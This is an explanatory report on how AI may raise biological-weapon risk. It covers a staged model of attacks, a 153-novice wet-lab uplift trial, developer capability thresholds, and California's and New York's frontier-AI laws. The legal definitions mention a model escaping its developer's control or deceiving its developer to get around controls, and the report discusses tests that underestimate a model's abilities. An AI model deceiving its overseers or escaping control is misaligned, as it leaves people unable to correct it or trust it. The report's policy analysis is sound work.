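# How governments are beginning to regulate AI developers over biological threats

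## How AI bears on biological threats, and what the law already covered

Biological weapons are micro-organisms, viruses or toxins used deliberately to cause disease or death in people, animals or crops. Almost every state has renounced them by treaty, and for half a century governments have policed that ban by watching states, laboratories and stocks of dangerous material. Advanced AI adds another party, the developer, which is the company or group that trains and releases a model. Starting in 2023, a US executive order briefly placed duties on developers. Several governments have imposed such duties since 2025, chiefly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. They fear that such a model could give a would-be attacker help that once had to come from a trained biologist.

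### From an idea to a harm

A person who wants to cause harm with a biological agent has to get through several stages. They need knowledge of the agent and how people handle it, and a design if they mean to alter a natural agent. They then have to obtain material, either living stock or synthetic DNA that a company makes to order. Next comes laboratory work, including growing, testing and producing the agent, and finally release. Papers divide these stages differently. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), a paper about one protein model, lists seven steps, starting with the intention to attack. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) starts with information gathering and lists procurement, synthesis and scale-up separately. In both versions, failure at any stage ends the attempt.

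Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, put this into a formula. Let p₁ be the chance of getting through the first stage, p₂ the chance of getting through the second given success at the first, and so on. The chance that the whole attempt succeeds is then the product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Expected harm per year is the number of attempts, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the harm a success would do. AI could raise any of the three.

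Suppose, using invented numbers, that an amateur has a one in two chance of acquiring the knowledge, one in two of producing a workable design, one in five of obtaining material, one in ten of managing the laboratory work and one in five of carrying out a release. The chance of succeeding at all five stages is one in 1,000. An AI model that made knowledge and design certain would raise it to one in 250, the most that help with those two stages could achieve. Help that raised only the laboratory stage, from one in ten to one in two, would raise the total to one in 200. Help therefore matters most at the stages where people are now most likely to fail. Nobody has defensible real numbers for this calculation. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a common danger threshold for biology this way and found the public evidence too thin.

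Small gains at several steps of an attack can add up. The ESM3 paper makes this point in response to researchers who hold that a specialised biology tool matters only if it can change the outcome by itself. It cites a 2020 mathematical analysis by Sandberg and Nelson, which found that making several steps easier at once raises the chance of success much as removing steps would, assuming that attackers and attacks follow a power law. The product formula also supports this, since doubling the chance of success at each of four stages multiplies the overall chance by sixteen.

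### Which AI systems matter at which stage

General models, the kind behind chatbots, help mostly by providing knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment written for governments, they can gather scattered information, fit it to a user's situation and troubleshoot laboratory errors, in some cases over live video. They can also supply some tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually learn only by working in a lab, which could extend their influence to the laboratory stage. How much they help at that stage is disputed, and controlled tests have so far found that they help much more with work on a screen than with work by hand.

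Specialised biology models, which learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text, are relevant to designing proteins and organisms. AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, while other models generate new sequences. ESM3, for example, produced a working fluorescent protein that shared only 58% of its sequence with the nearest known one. Researchers used the Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of these proved viable in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues, who collect these results, add that no published study has taken an AI-designed human pathogen from design to experimental confirmation. They also stress that designing a working protein, a viable organism, and an organism that spreads and causes disease are separate achievements.

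The ESM3 paper goes further and argues that the model could make four of the paper's seven steps easier: design, build, learn and weaponisation. That conclusion comes from matching the model's known abilities to a diagram of the steps, and no experiment supports it.

Automated laboratories affect hands-on laboratory work, the stage where amateurs are most likely to fail. The US Congressional Research Service's briefing *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) describes "self-driving" laboratories that run experiments with little or no human participation. BioMARS, a system cited by Chan and colleagues, combines AI agents with a two-armed robot and grows cell cultures about as well as a person does. Such machines are still specialised equipment used by professionals. If they became common and lightly supervised, the need for manual skill would be less of a barrier to misuse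 than it is now.

The boundaries between the three kinds of system are also weakening. AI agents can already operate biology models and laboratory equipment on a user's plain-language instructions, so a person who does not know how to run a protein-design program may be able to have an agent run it.

### Uplift, dual use, biosafety and biosecurity

*Uplift* is how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with other resources such as web search. Suppose 200 beginners each try to grow a harmless bacterium. Of the 100 who have only web search, 40 succeed. Of the 100 who also have an AI model, 55 succeed, so the uplift is 15 percentage points. A model can contain a great deal of information and still give little uplift if the same information is already on the web. Researchers use harmless substitutes because a realistic test could break national security law or the weapons treaties,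 so every published figure measures the danger only indirectly.

Uplift also depends on who receives it. Chan and colleagues expect a lone actor to gain information but remain unable to do the physical work, whereas an organised group can combine its members' skills to put the same information to use. A state programme gains less in relative terms because it is already so capable, though even a small improvement could matter more in absolute terms.

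*Dual use* describes knowledge or tools that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. During the Covid-19 pandemic, scientists used protein models to speed up vaccine work by predicting which variants of the virus might escape immunity. The same kind of prediction would also interest someone who wanted to produce such a variant. If a government bans a tool to prevent harmful use, it loses the beneficial use too, and many of the tools can no longer be withdrawn. One survey cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. Another rated 23% of leading tools as having high potential for misuse, and found that 61.5% of those were fully open source. The latter percentage is based on a small sample, about eight of 13 tools, because Chan and colleagues put the number of tools assessed in detail at 57.

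*Biosafety* means measures against accidents with biological agents, and *biosecurity* means measures against their deliberate misuse, theft or release. For a university freezer full of bacterial samples, biosafety includes gloves and a spill kit, while biosecurity includes a lock and a record of who holds the key.

### The law before AI

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It forbids its parties to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons; the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only their use. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide by the UN disarmament office (UNODA), 189 states are parties and four more have signed. Whether the ban covers an agent depends on its purpose. The Federation of American Scientists summarises the treaty as covering agents in types and quantities that have no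 peaceful justification, so a vaccine maker may grow a pathogen that would be banned in a weapons programme.

The Convention binds states and does not directly bind companies. Article III forbids a state to help anyone else acquire such weapons, and Article IV requires it to take any measures needed to enforce the ban at home. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council. The treaty does not provide for routine inspections. In 1991, its parties first set up a group of experts to study verification.

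The United States passed its main criminal statute under the treaty, the *Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989* (1990), fifteen years after ratifying. The act provides for up to life in prison for anyone who knowingly develops, produces, acquires or possesses a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon, or who knowingly helps a foreign state or an organisation to do so. Congress stated in the act that it did not intend to restrict peaceful research. It later widened the law, as recorded in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*. In 1996 it added attempts, threats and conspiracies to the crime, and in 2001 it created a lesser offence, with up to ten years in prison, for knowingly possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose reasonably justifies. Prosecutors who bring the lesser charge do not have to prove that the person meant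 to build a weapon.

This law applies far more easily to a malicious user of AI than to a developer, because it depends on what a person knew and intended, and the objects it forbids are physical. A company that sells general access to a model without knowing about one customer's plans hardly fits the wording.

The Federal Select Agent Program regulates laboratories that hold any of 63 dangerous organisms and toxins, including anthrax, smallpox and ricin. In 1995 police arrested a microbiologist who had bought three vials of plague bacteria under false pretences, and he was convicted of mail and wire fraud. Congress was worried by how easily people could obtain such material legally, and the next year it ordered a list of dangerous agents and a registration system. It tightened both after the anthrax attacks of 2001 killed five people. Two agencies run the program together, one for human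 disease and one for animals and plants. A laboratory must register before it may hold any listed agent, the FBI checks each person who will have access, and the laboratory must report every theft, loss or release. In 2024 there were 230 registered organisations, and inspectors made 196 inspections. The program reports no confirmed theft from a registered organisation since 2003. That is a good record, but the program covers only the materials on its list, not designs that exist only on a computer.

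In November 2026 the Congressional Research Service found no overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties, apart from the Select Agent Program. It also found that Congress had enacted no law giving an agency broad authority over AI. A mixture of narrower laws, official guidance, conditions on research funding and self-governance covers the rest.

A laboratory that takes federal money agrees by contract to follow the rules that come with it. The White House set such conditions twice in 2026, for high-risk research in July and for purchases of synthetic DNA in November. Self-governance is older. Most DNA sellers belong to an industry consortium whose members agree to check both their customers and the sequences they order. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, argues that this mix of rules and voluntary measures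 leaves gaps for adversaries while still burdening innovators. Kuiken (2024), in *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*, presented a single framework law as one option for Congress, which has not taken it up.

### How AI developers came into view

Unlike these instruments, President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 put a duty on companies that train AI models. The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2023), defined "dual-use foundation models" as large general models that pose a serious risk to security or public health. Its first example of such a risk was making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use biological and other weapons of mass destruction. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards, so the test was what the model could do without them.

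Developers of these models had to give the government the results of their red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Until official guidance on such tests existed, the reports had to include any tests of whether the model made biological weapons easier for non-state actors to obtain. The order, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), also set interim thresholds for the amount of computation used in training, above which the duty applied. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations for most models and a thousand times lower, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, so the duty also covered much smaller systems. Developers did not need a permit to release a model.

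A separate part of the order told agencies to make DNA screening a condition of life-science funding. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, welcomed the idea but noted that the condition would cover most biological research and still miss a lone attacker who takes no federal money.

President Trump cancelled this executive order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, as the White House (2025) later confirmed to Congress. A further order that month required officials to review everything agencies had done under the cancelled order (Federal Register, 2025). The DNA provision remained in policy longer than the rest. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* traces it into a new executive order on biological research and then into the administration's AI plan.

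Model developers' own policies took the place of the federal rule. During 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each released models with extra biological safeguards, and OpenAI and Anthropic described theirs as a precaution taken without definitive evidence of danger. Pressure for public rules continued, and in December Pannu (2025), a biosecurity specialist, urged Congress to let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, define the narrow subset of biological models that pose risks to society. California and New York passed laws that require frontier developers to address catastrophic risks, which Anterola and colleagues summarise as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over a billion dollars in damage.

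The White House partly returned to oversight on 2 June 2026, with an order that invites companies to let the government examine new frontier models before release. Participation is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order selects models by their cyber abilities, whereas the 2023 order had named biological weapons.

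### Where a government can act

A government can intervene at several stages of this chain, but the safeguards at each stage have their own weaknesses. *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard study of US biosecurity (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), divides prevention into four separate problems: general models, biological data, biological AI tools, and DNA screening together with laboratories. Restricting training data, for example, is not enough on its own. Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but other researchers later restored a modest part of the missing ability with further training.

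| Point of action | What a government can do there | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Require the company to assess and reduce catastrophic risks | California's and New York's laws; the EU's AI Act |
| Model | Examine a system before its release | The US executive order of June 2026 |
| Training data | Limit or track the use of hazardous biological data | Proposals for binding federal rules |
| DNA seller | Require checks on orders and customers | The US rules on screening DNA orders |
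| Laboratory | Forbid or condition dangerous experiments | The US policy on high-risk biology research |
| User | Punish misuse, or set terms for who gets fuller access | Scientists cut off by Anthropic, and verified access |

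## The trial with 153 novices, and what tests of AI models show

The duties on model developers rest on the claim that a frontier model gives a would-be attacker real uplift. Until 2026, most of the public evidence for this came from written tests. In one, the Virology Capabilities Test, a model has to pick every correct answer from a list for questions written by experts. By early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 was beating 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Written tests didn't measure whether an amateur with o3 could do more at a laboratory bench than an amateur with a search engine, and hardly anyone had tested that.

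### Eight weeks at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial on the question. The non-profit Active Site ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Four in five were undergraduates, and half came from a biological field. They worked through 39 four-hour sessions for hourly pay and a bonus at the end. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, was one of two funders. It had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

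All participants first took a four-hour course in using AI. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The models ran without safeguard classifiers, which are separate AI systems that normally monitor conversations and block those that look dangerous. The trial therefore measured how much the models could help a novice, which may be more than the public versions would have helped.

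The work imitated reverse genetics, the building of a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus. The five tasks were measuring out small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, joining pieces of DNA, producing the virus and measuring RNA. The middle three were the core tasks, and the main outcome, registered in advance, was completing all three. Participants received safety training and a goal for each task, but no protocol or teaching. They chose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

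| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | Ratio 0.79; 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | P = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, those who attended nearly every session | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | P = 0.025 |

The AI group did slightly worse on the main outcome, by a margin that chance could easily explain. It had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, but among all participants none of the differences in the four main laboratory tasks were statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance, and the AI group also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. The significant result in the last row warrants some caution because it comes from a subset of participants and is one of several comparisons.

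To look for partial progress, Hong and colleagues broke the four main tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the AI group than of the other group reached 21 of them. Using a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI increased success on a typical task 1.4-fold, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the registered outcome. It suggests a modest benefit but does not establish one.

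### What the null result excludes

Only nine people in the trial completed the core tasks, so the comparison between groups is very imprecise. The 95% interval for the ratio of completion rates with AI to those without runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The true effect could plausibly be anything from AI cutting a novice's chance of finishing by three quarters to AI raising it from about 7% to about 17%.

The team had planned the trial around much higher success rates, 18.8% with the internet alone and 40.4% with AI. The ratio of those rates is about 2.1, which lies inside the interval, so the trial did not rule out the relative effect it was designed to detect. Hong and colleagues later calculated that a trial with so few finishers would have had about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of finishing with AI, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

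The trial is more informative about absolute success rates. Four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded, which a standard calculation shows is hard to reconcile with a true success rate above about 13%. Most specialists had expected a far higher rate. Before the outcome was known, Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 people with a strong forecasting record, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict it. The median forecast for the AI group was 27%. The virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, were furthest off, with a median of 40%. They had also expected 30% of the internet-only group to finish.

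The data are strong evidence against the claim that a large minority of beginners with a mid-2025 chatbot and a stocked laboratory could get through the core work in two months. They provide little evidence about whether AI doubled a small chance of success. Such a doubling at the laboratory stage would matter for policy because, all else equal, it would double the expected harm.

Many of the forecasters found the result mildly reassuring. Parry and colleagues had asked them to estimate the probability that in 2028 humans would cause an outbreak, accidentally or deliberately, that kills at least 100,000 people or does a trillion dollars of damage. After learning the result, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, nine raised it and 30 did not change it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

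The trial also left out parts of a real attempt. The team supplied the laboratory and materials, participants did the tasks separately rather than as one workflow, and the DNA task was easier than its real counterpart. These differences suggest that a real novice would do worse. Other limits of the trial suggest that a real novice would do better. It lasted only eight weeks, and two in five of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine, although a photograph of a failing experiment is an obvious thing to ask about.

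### Where the AI group went wrong

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) tested a popular explanation of the result, that beginners fail because they lack manual skill, so no amount of good advice would help them. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans are part of a team from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND that went through the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models.

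They concentrated on a decision in the DNA task that needs no manual skill. Before joining any DNA, a participant had to choose the right pieces from a bank of 17 and the right method for joining them. A person can make these choices entirely on a computer, so a language model should help most with this step. In the original count, 60 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 of them requested the correct ones. Only 12 went on to produce the correct DNA, so nearly four in five of those 56 appear to have failed in the lab.

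The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested several pieces, only some of them correct, and had then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination of pieces, and another four had the right pieces but used the wrong method. That left 29 people whose experiment could have worked. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about double the 21% that the original count implied.

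Rodriguez and colleagues describe 41% as an upper limit on the success rate. The people who chose wrongly might also have failed at the bench, and those who chose correctly may have been more careful workers in general. More than half of the 29 still failed, so even people with a sound plan often had trouble at the bench. But bad advice clearly caused some of the failures that had looked like clumsiness. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that the models often produced wrong sequences and recommended wrong materials. A beginner would struggle to catch such mistakes, and beginners in the trial had nobody else to ask.

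Rodriguez and colleagues found that models released in 2026 no longer make several of these consequential mistakes and handle the vague, incomplete questions that beginners tend to ask much better than older models do. The trial's participants used older models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4, and GPT-5 became available only in the last weeks. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic has released Claude Opus 5.5. The trial is therefore not evidence that these newer models give novices little help in a laboratory.

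The internet-only group's results should stay useful for longer, because they show what beginners can do without AI. METR says experts had seriously disagreed about this baseline. Researchers can measure new models against it in future trials.

Even when a model gives better advice about choosing DNA, a novice has to recognise that the advice is good, stick to it and carry it out. The reanalysis doesn't show how many more people would have finished the DNA task with a 2026 model, or how they would have done at virus production, the next core task. Finding out would take another trial in a real laboratory, and none of comparable size with 2026 models seems to have reported results. The forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey expected such a repeat to find a small change, with median forecasts of 7% of the AI group finishing in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

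### How much protection hands-on skill gives

Many biosecurity specialists have counted on tacit knowledge to keep amateurs from succeeding. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that this confidence comes from lumping together skills of very different difficulty. They and their colleagues at SecureBio estimate that simple manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without it, while learning to run a whole protocol in order takes weeks to months and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They think the simplest route to misuse requires only the easier skills, and they point out that 7,500 students, some still in high school, compete each year to engineer biological systems.

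Their argument is weaker because most of those students had teachers. The trial is a better test because its participants had none, and its results support each side on a different task. More than half of the internet-only group learned to grow human cells, a skill that specialists had thought was hard to learn without a mentor. Hong and colleagues say this challenges the usual assumption about tacit knowledge. But almost everyone who could grow cells failed to complete the rest of the core tasks, with or without AI.

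Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that watching someone else do the physical work helped them most. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to find it less helpful, while the people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them. Similarly, Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that professional scientists use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory than elsewhere.

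Machines could take over some of the handwork. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biosecurity tests for AI agents, a language model wrote instructions for a laboratory robot to join DNA using a standard procedure. People passed error messages back to the model until the program ran. All three experiments then produced the right DNA. This was one routine procedure on equipment that people had already set up, so it does not show that robots can replace a skilled person across a whole workflow.

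### From test results to capability thresholds

Developers decide how to release a model without waiting for laboratory trials. They set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which they require stronger safeguards, and test whether a new model has reached one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has three tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The company prioritizes biological tests because biological threats could do the most harm.

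A Tier 1 model gives little advantage over public information, or only minor help to experts. A Tier 2 model gives novices meaningful help in creating *known* biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. A Tier 3 model can either enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous *novel* threat or, when connected to tools and equipment, complete the full engineering or synthesis of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention.

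OpenAI begins its assessment with automated tests before release. It decides in advance what score on each test would suggest that a model may have reached the next tier. A low score can help rule this out. If a model scores high, OpenAI turns to evidence that takes more work to gather, such as attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model or evaluations by outside organisations, because a high score alone does not prove that the model has reached the tier. The company then weighs all the evidence together. If it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may treat the model as having crossed it. It then adds safeguards, and it does not release the model while the remaining risk exceeds what it considers acceptable.

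OpenAI wrote this document to satisfy laws in California and the European Union. Its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for its own approach and covers practices that go beyond the law. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework because the company no longer thought it suited the systems it was building, owing to their cyber capability rather than biology. The following month, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model it had rated "Critical", for its ability to find and exploit security flaws.

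Anthropic similarly distinguishes known from novel threats, with a lower threshold for help with non-novel chemical or biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel ones. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic treated the model as reaching the lower threshold. Users could see the effect in a notice, reproduced in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), saying that Opus 5.5 was more capable than earlier Opus models and therefore had stronger safeguards, which might flag work close to biology research. In November, Anthropic judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold.

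The trial with 153 novices is relevant only to the lower of these thresholds, and it is an imperfect test even of that one, because OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background and many of the trial's participants had less preparation. The higher thresholds mostly concern what AI adds to the work of experts. METR calls for pilots of studies with experts now, but expects such studies to be much harder to run than novice trials, because expert teams are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed measure of success for new research. A developer that judges a model to be below the higher threshold therefore has no laboratory trial with experts to support that judgment.

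In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5.2 but doubted that tests of this kind would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance. His doubt is reasonable, because a test shows only what a model did with one set of instructions and tools. OpenAI therefore treats the ability it draws out in a single assessment as a lower bound. A model's true ability can be well above that bound. In *LabBench* (2026), Reilly, Damon and McKinnon gave AI agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria, but one-sentence hints showed that the agents already had the relevant knowledge. A better prompt or a new tool could similarly bring out an ability after release that a test had missed.

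Developers respond to this problem with safety margins, treating a model as dangerous before there is proof that it is. This gives some protection against a jump in capability, but it also means restricting a model that may turn out to be harmless and refusing some of its users' questions.

### Written tests and laboratory trials as grounds for law

In 2026, written tests and laboratory trials give legislators conflicting evidence of danger. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) covers work done entirely on a computer. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with AI got about 17% of answers right, against 5% for novices with only the internet. Accuracy thus rose a little more than threefold; the paper's figure of 4.16-fold uplift, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, is a ratio of odds. In one coding task on DNA fragments, average scores rose from 0.17 to 0.78. The exception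 was a set of long-form virology questions, where the two groups scored about the same.

Both results can be correct, since they measure different things. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) gives an example of two abilities that people easily confuse. A model's ability to spot errors that a tester has planted in a published protocol is not direct evidence that it can help somebody work out why a real experiment has failed, although the two abilities may overlap. Batalis, a biochemist at CSET, objects only to drawing broader claims from such tests than they support. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* addresses the same weakness with a test built on raw experimental data, because existing tests use images selected for publication and may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work.

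Some newer uplift studies fall between the two types. In a small trial described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection had novices spend five hours planning, but not attempting, the reconstruction of a virus that could serve as a weapon. Some participants used Reflection's new model Beam and others used Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Specialists scored the plans against 14 indicators. Reflection can use the comparison to judge whether Beam would add to the help that people can already get elsewhere, which is reasonable to check before releasing a model. But a plan that scores well may still fail in practice, and Reflection acknowledges in the report that the exercise did not account for laboratory skill, troubleshooting or access to materials. Reflection has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

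The obvious remedy is to run more laboratory trials, but time and skilled staff are scarcer than money. METR puts the cost of the Active Site trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, both written tests. The trial took four people more than a year, and developers launched four new frontier models while participants were still working. A company usually has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. If a law required laboratory proof of danger before any duty applied, the evidence would always be about models that had already been superseded.

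Written tests are fast enough to use on every release, but they are much less reassuring than they were. A score below that of experts was a reasonable sign that a model could not do much harm. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, and a high score does not show whether a model could do much harm. Anyone who had used the 2025 scores to predict laboratory success would have expected far too much, as the virologists did.

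These weaknesses suggest using written tests and laboratory trials for different decisions. A high score on a written test is enough to justify light duties that are easy to reverse, such as further testing, reporting or safeguards that a company can later relax. Stronger measures, such as keeping a model off the market or cutting whole groups of scientists off from it, need better evidence of what people can do with it. METR proposes a similar division for companies, with written tests for each release and laboratory trials about twice a year to check whether the written tests are still informative. It also wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, since the classifiers in use probably took months to develop.

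Parry and colleagues' survey gives some idea of what result would be worrying. Forecasters considered a future trial in which 25% of the AI group finished the core tasks, compared with 5% of the internet-only group. Assuming that result, their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. These estimates are opinions, but they link the amount of uplift to an amount of risk, which written test scores do not.

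METR's schedule works only for releases that a company can reverse. If a trial finds that a model that runs only on a company's servers is more dangerous than expected, the company can tighten its safeguards the same week. The developer of an open-weight model cannot do this once people have downloaded it, so for these models the evidence has to come before release.

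## California's and New York's laws on frontier AI developers

California was the first US state to turn the tests and capability thresholds that AI companies had adopted voluntarily into legal duties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. On 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect at the start of 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and in March 2026 signed an amendment that replaced its text with language very close to that of California's law. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

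### Which companies and which dangers

Both laws apply to *frontier developers*, meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A foundation model is one that learned from broad data, produces general output and can adapt to many different tasks. Most of the duties apply only to *large* frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The amended RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate (2026) as bill S. 8828, uses the same definitions almost word for word.

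Companies that only use, host or build applications on another company's model are not frontier developers, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A company that downloads an open-weight model and retrains it lightly probably isn't one either, because the definition depends on how much computation that company itself used. Specialised biology models such as ESM3 and Evo are very likely outside both laws, since they are not built for general output. Neither state copied the 2023 executive order's lower compute threshold for biology models.

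The definition of *catastrophic risk* covers biological weapons. The term means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. An attack on crops or livestock that hurt nobody could qualify if it caused enough property damage.

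The definition excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. A model that repeats a textbook protocol therefore creates no catastrophic risk in the legal sense, but one that works out why a particular user's experiment failed might, because no textbook contains that answer. This distinction is close to the idea of uplift. Neither law defines "expert-level", so the developer has to decide whether outscoring virologists on a written test is enough to show that a model has reached that level, or whether laboratory evidence is needed.

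### What developers must publish and report

A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*. The framework describes what safeguards the company applies and how it sets and assesses its capability thresholds, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft and manages danger from its internal use of a model. The company must review the framework at least once a year. When it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and outside evaluators' role.

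Smaller frontier developers only have to provide a basic transparency report on matters such as the model's intended uses, report incidents, and be honest in their statements about catastrophic risk. The civil penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large developers, so there is little means of enforcing smaller developers' duties.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
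|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that one occurred |
| Incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | The same |
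| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years, and a share of the office's costs |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| First public summary of incidents due | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |

The definition of a *critical safety incident* matters more than the deadlines. It covers the theft of a model's parameters or a loss of control, if either results in death or bodily injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The only kind of incident that requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

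California's whistleblower section protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. They may tell the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger to the public, or about a breach of the act. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. If an employee shows in court that a protected report contributed to a punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway. Other staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. New York's early drafts included whistleblower protection and third-party audits, but the final version has neither, as MultiState notes in *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

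### If a model could help with a biological weapon

Suppose that in 2027 a large developer is a month away from releasing a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, and its testers find that the model can give expert-level help with a known biological weapon. Under both laws it would have to take these steps:

1. It compares the finding with the thresholds in its published framework and applies the safeguards that the framework prescribes. The company wrote both.
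2. It reviews the test results and the adequacy of the safeguards before it decides to release the model or use it extensively in-house.
3. It sends the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California the company can set another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing, whereas New York's office has to agree to one.
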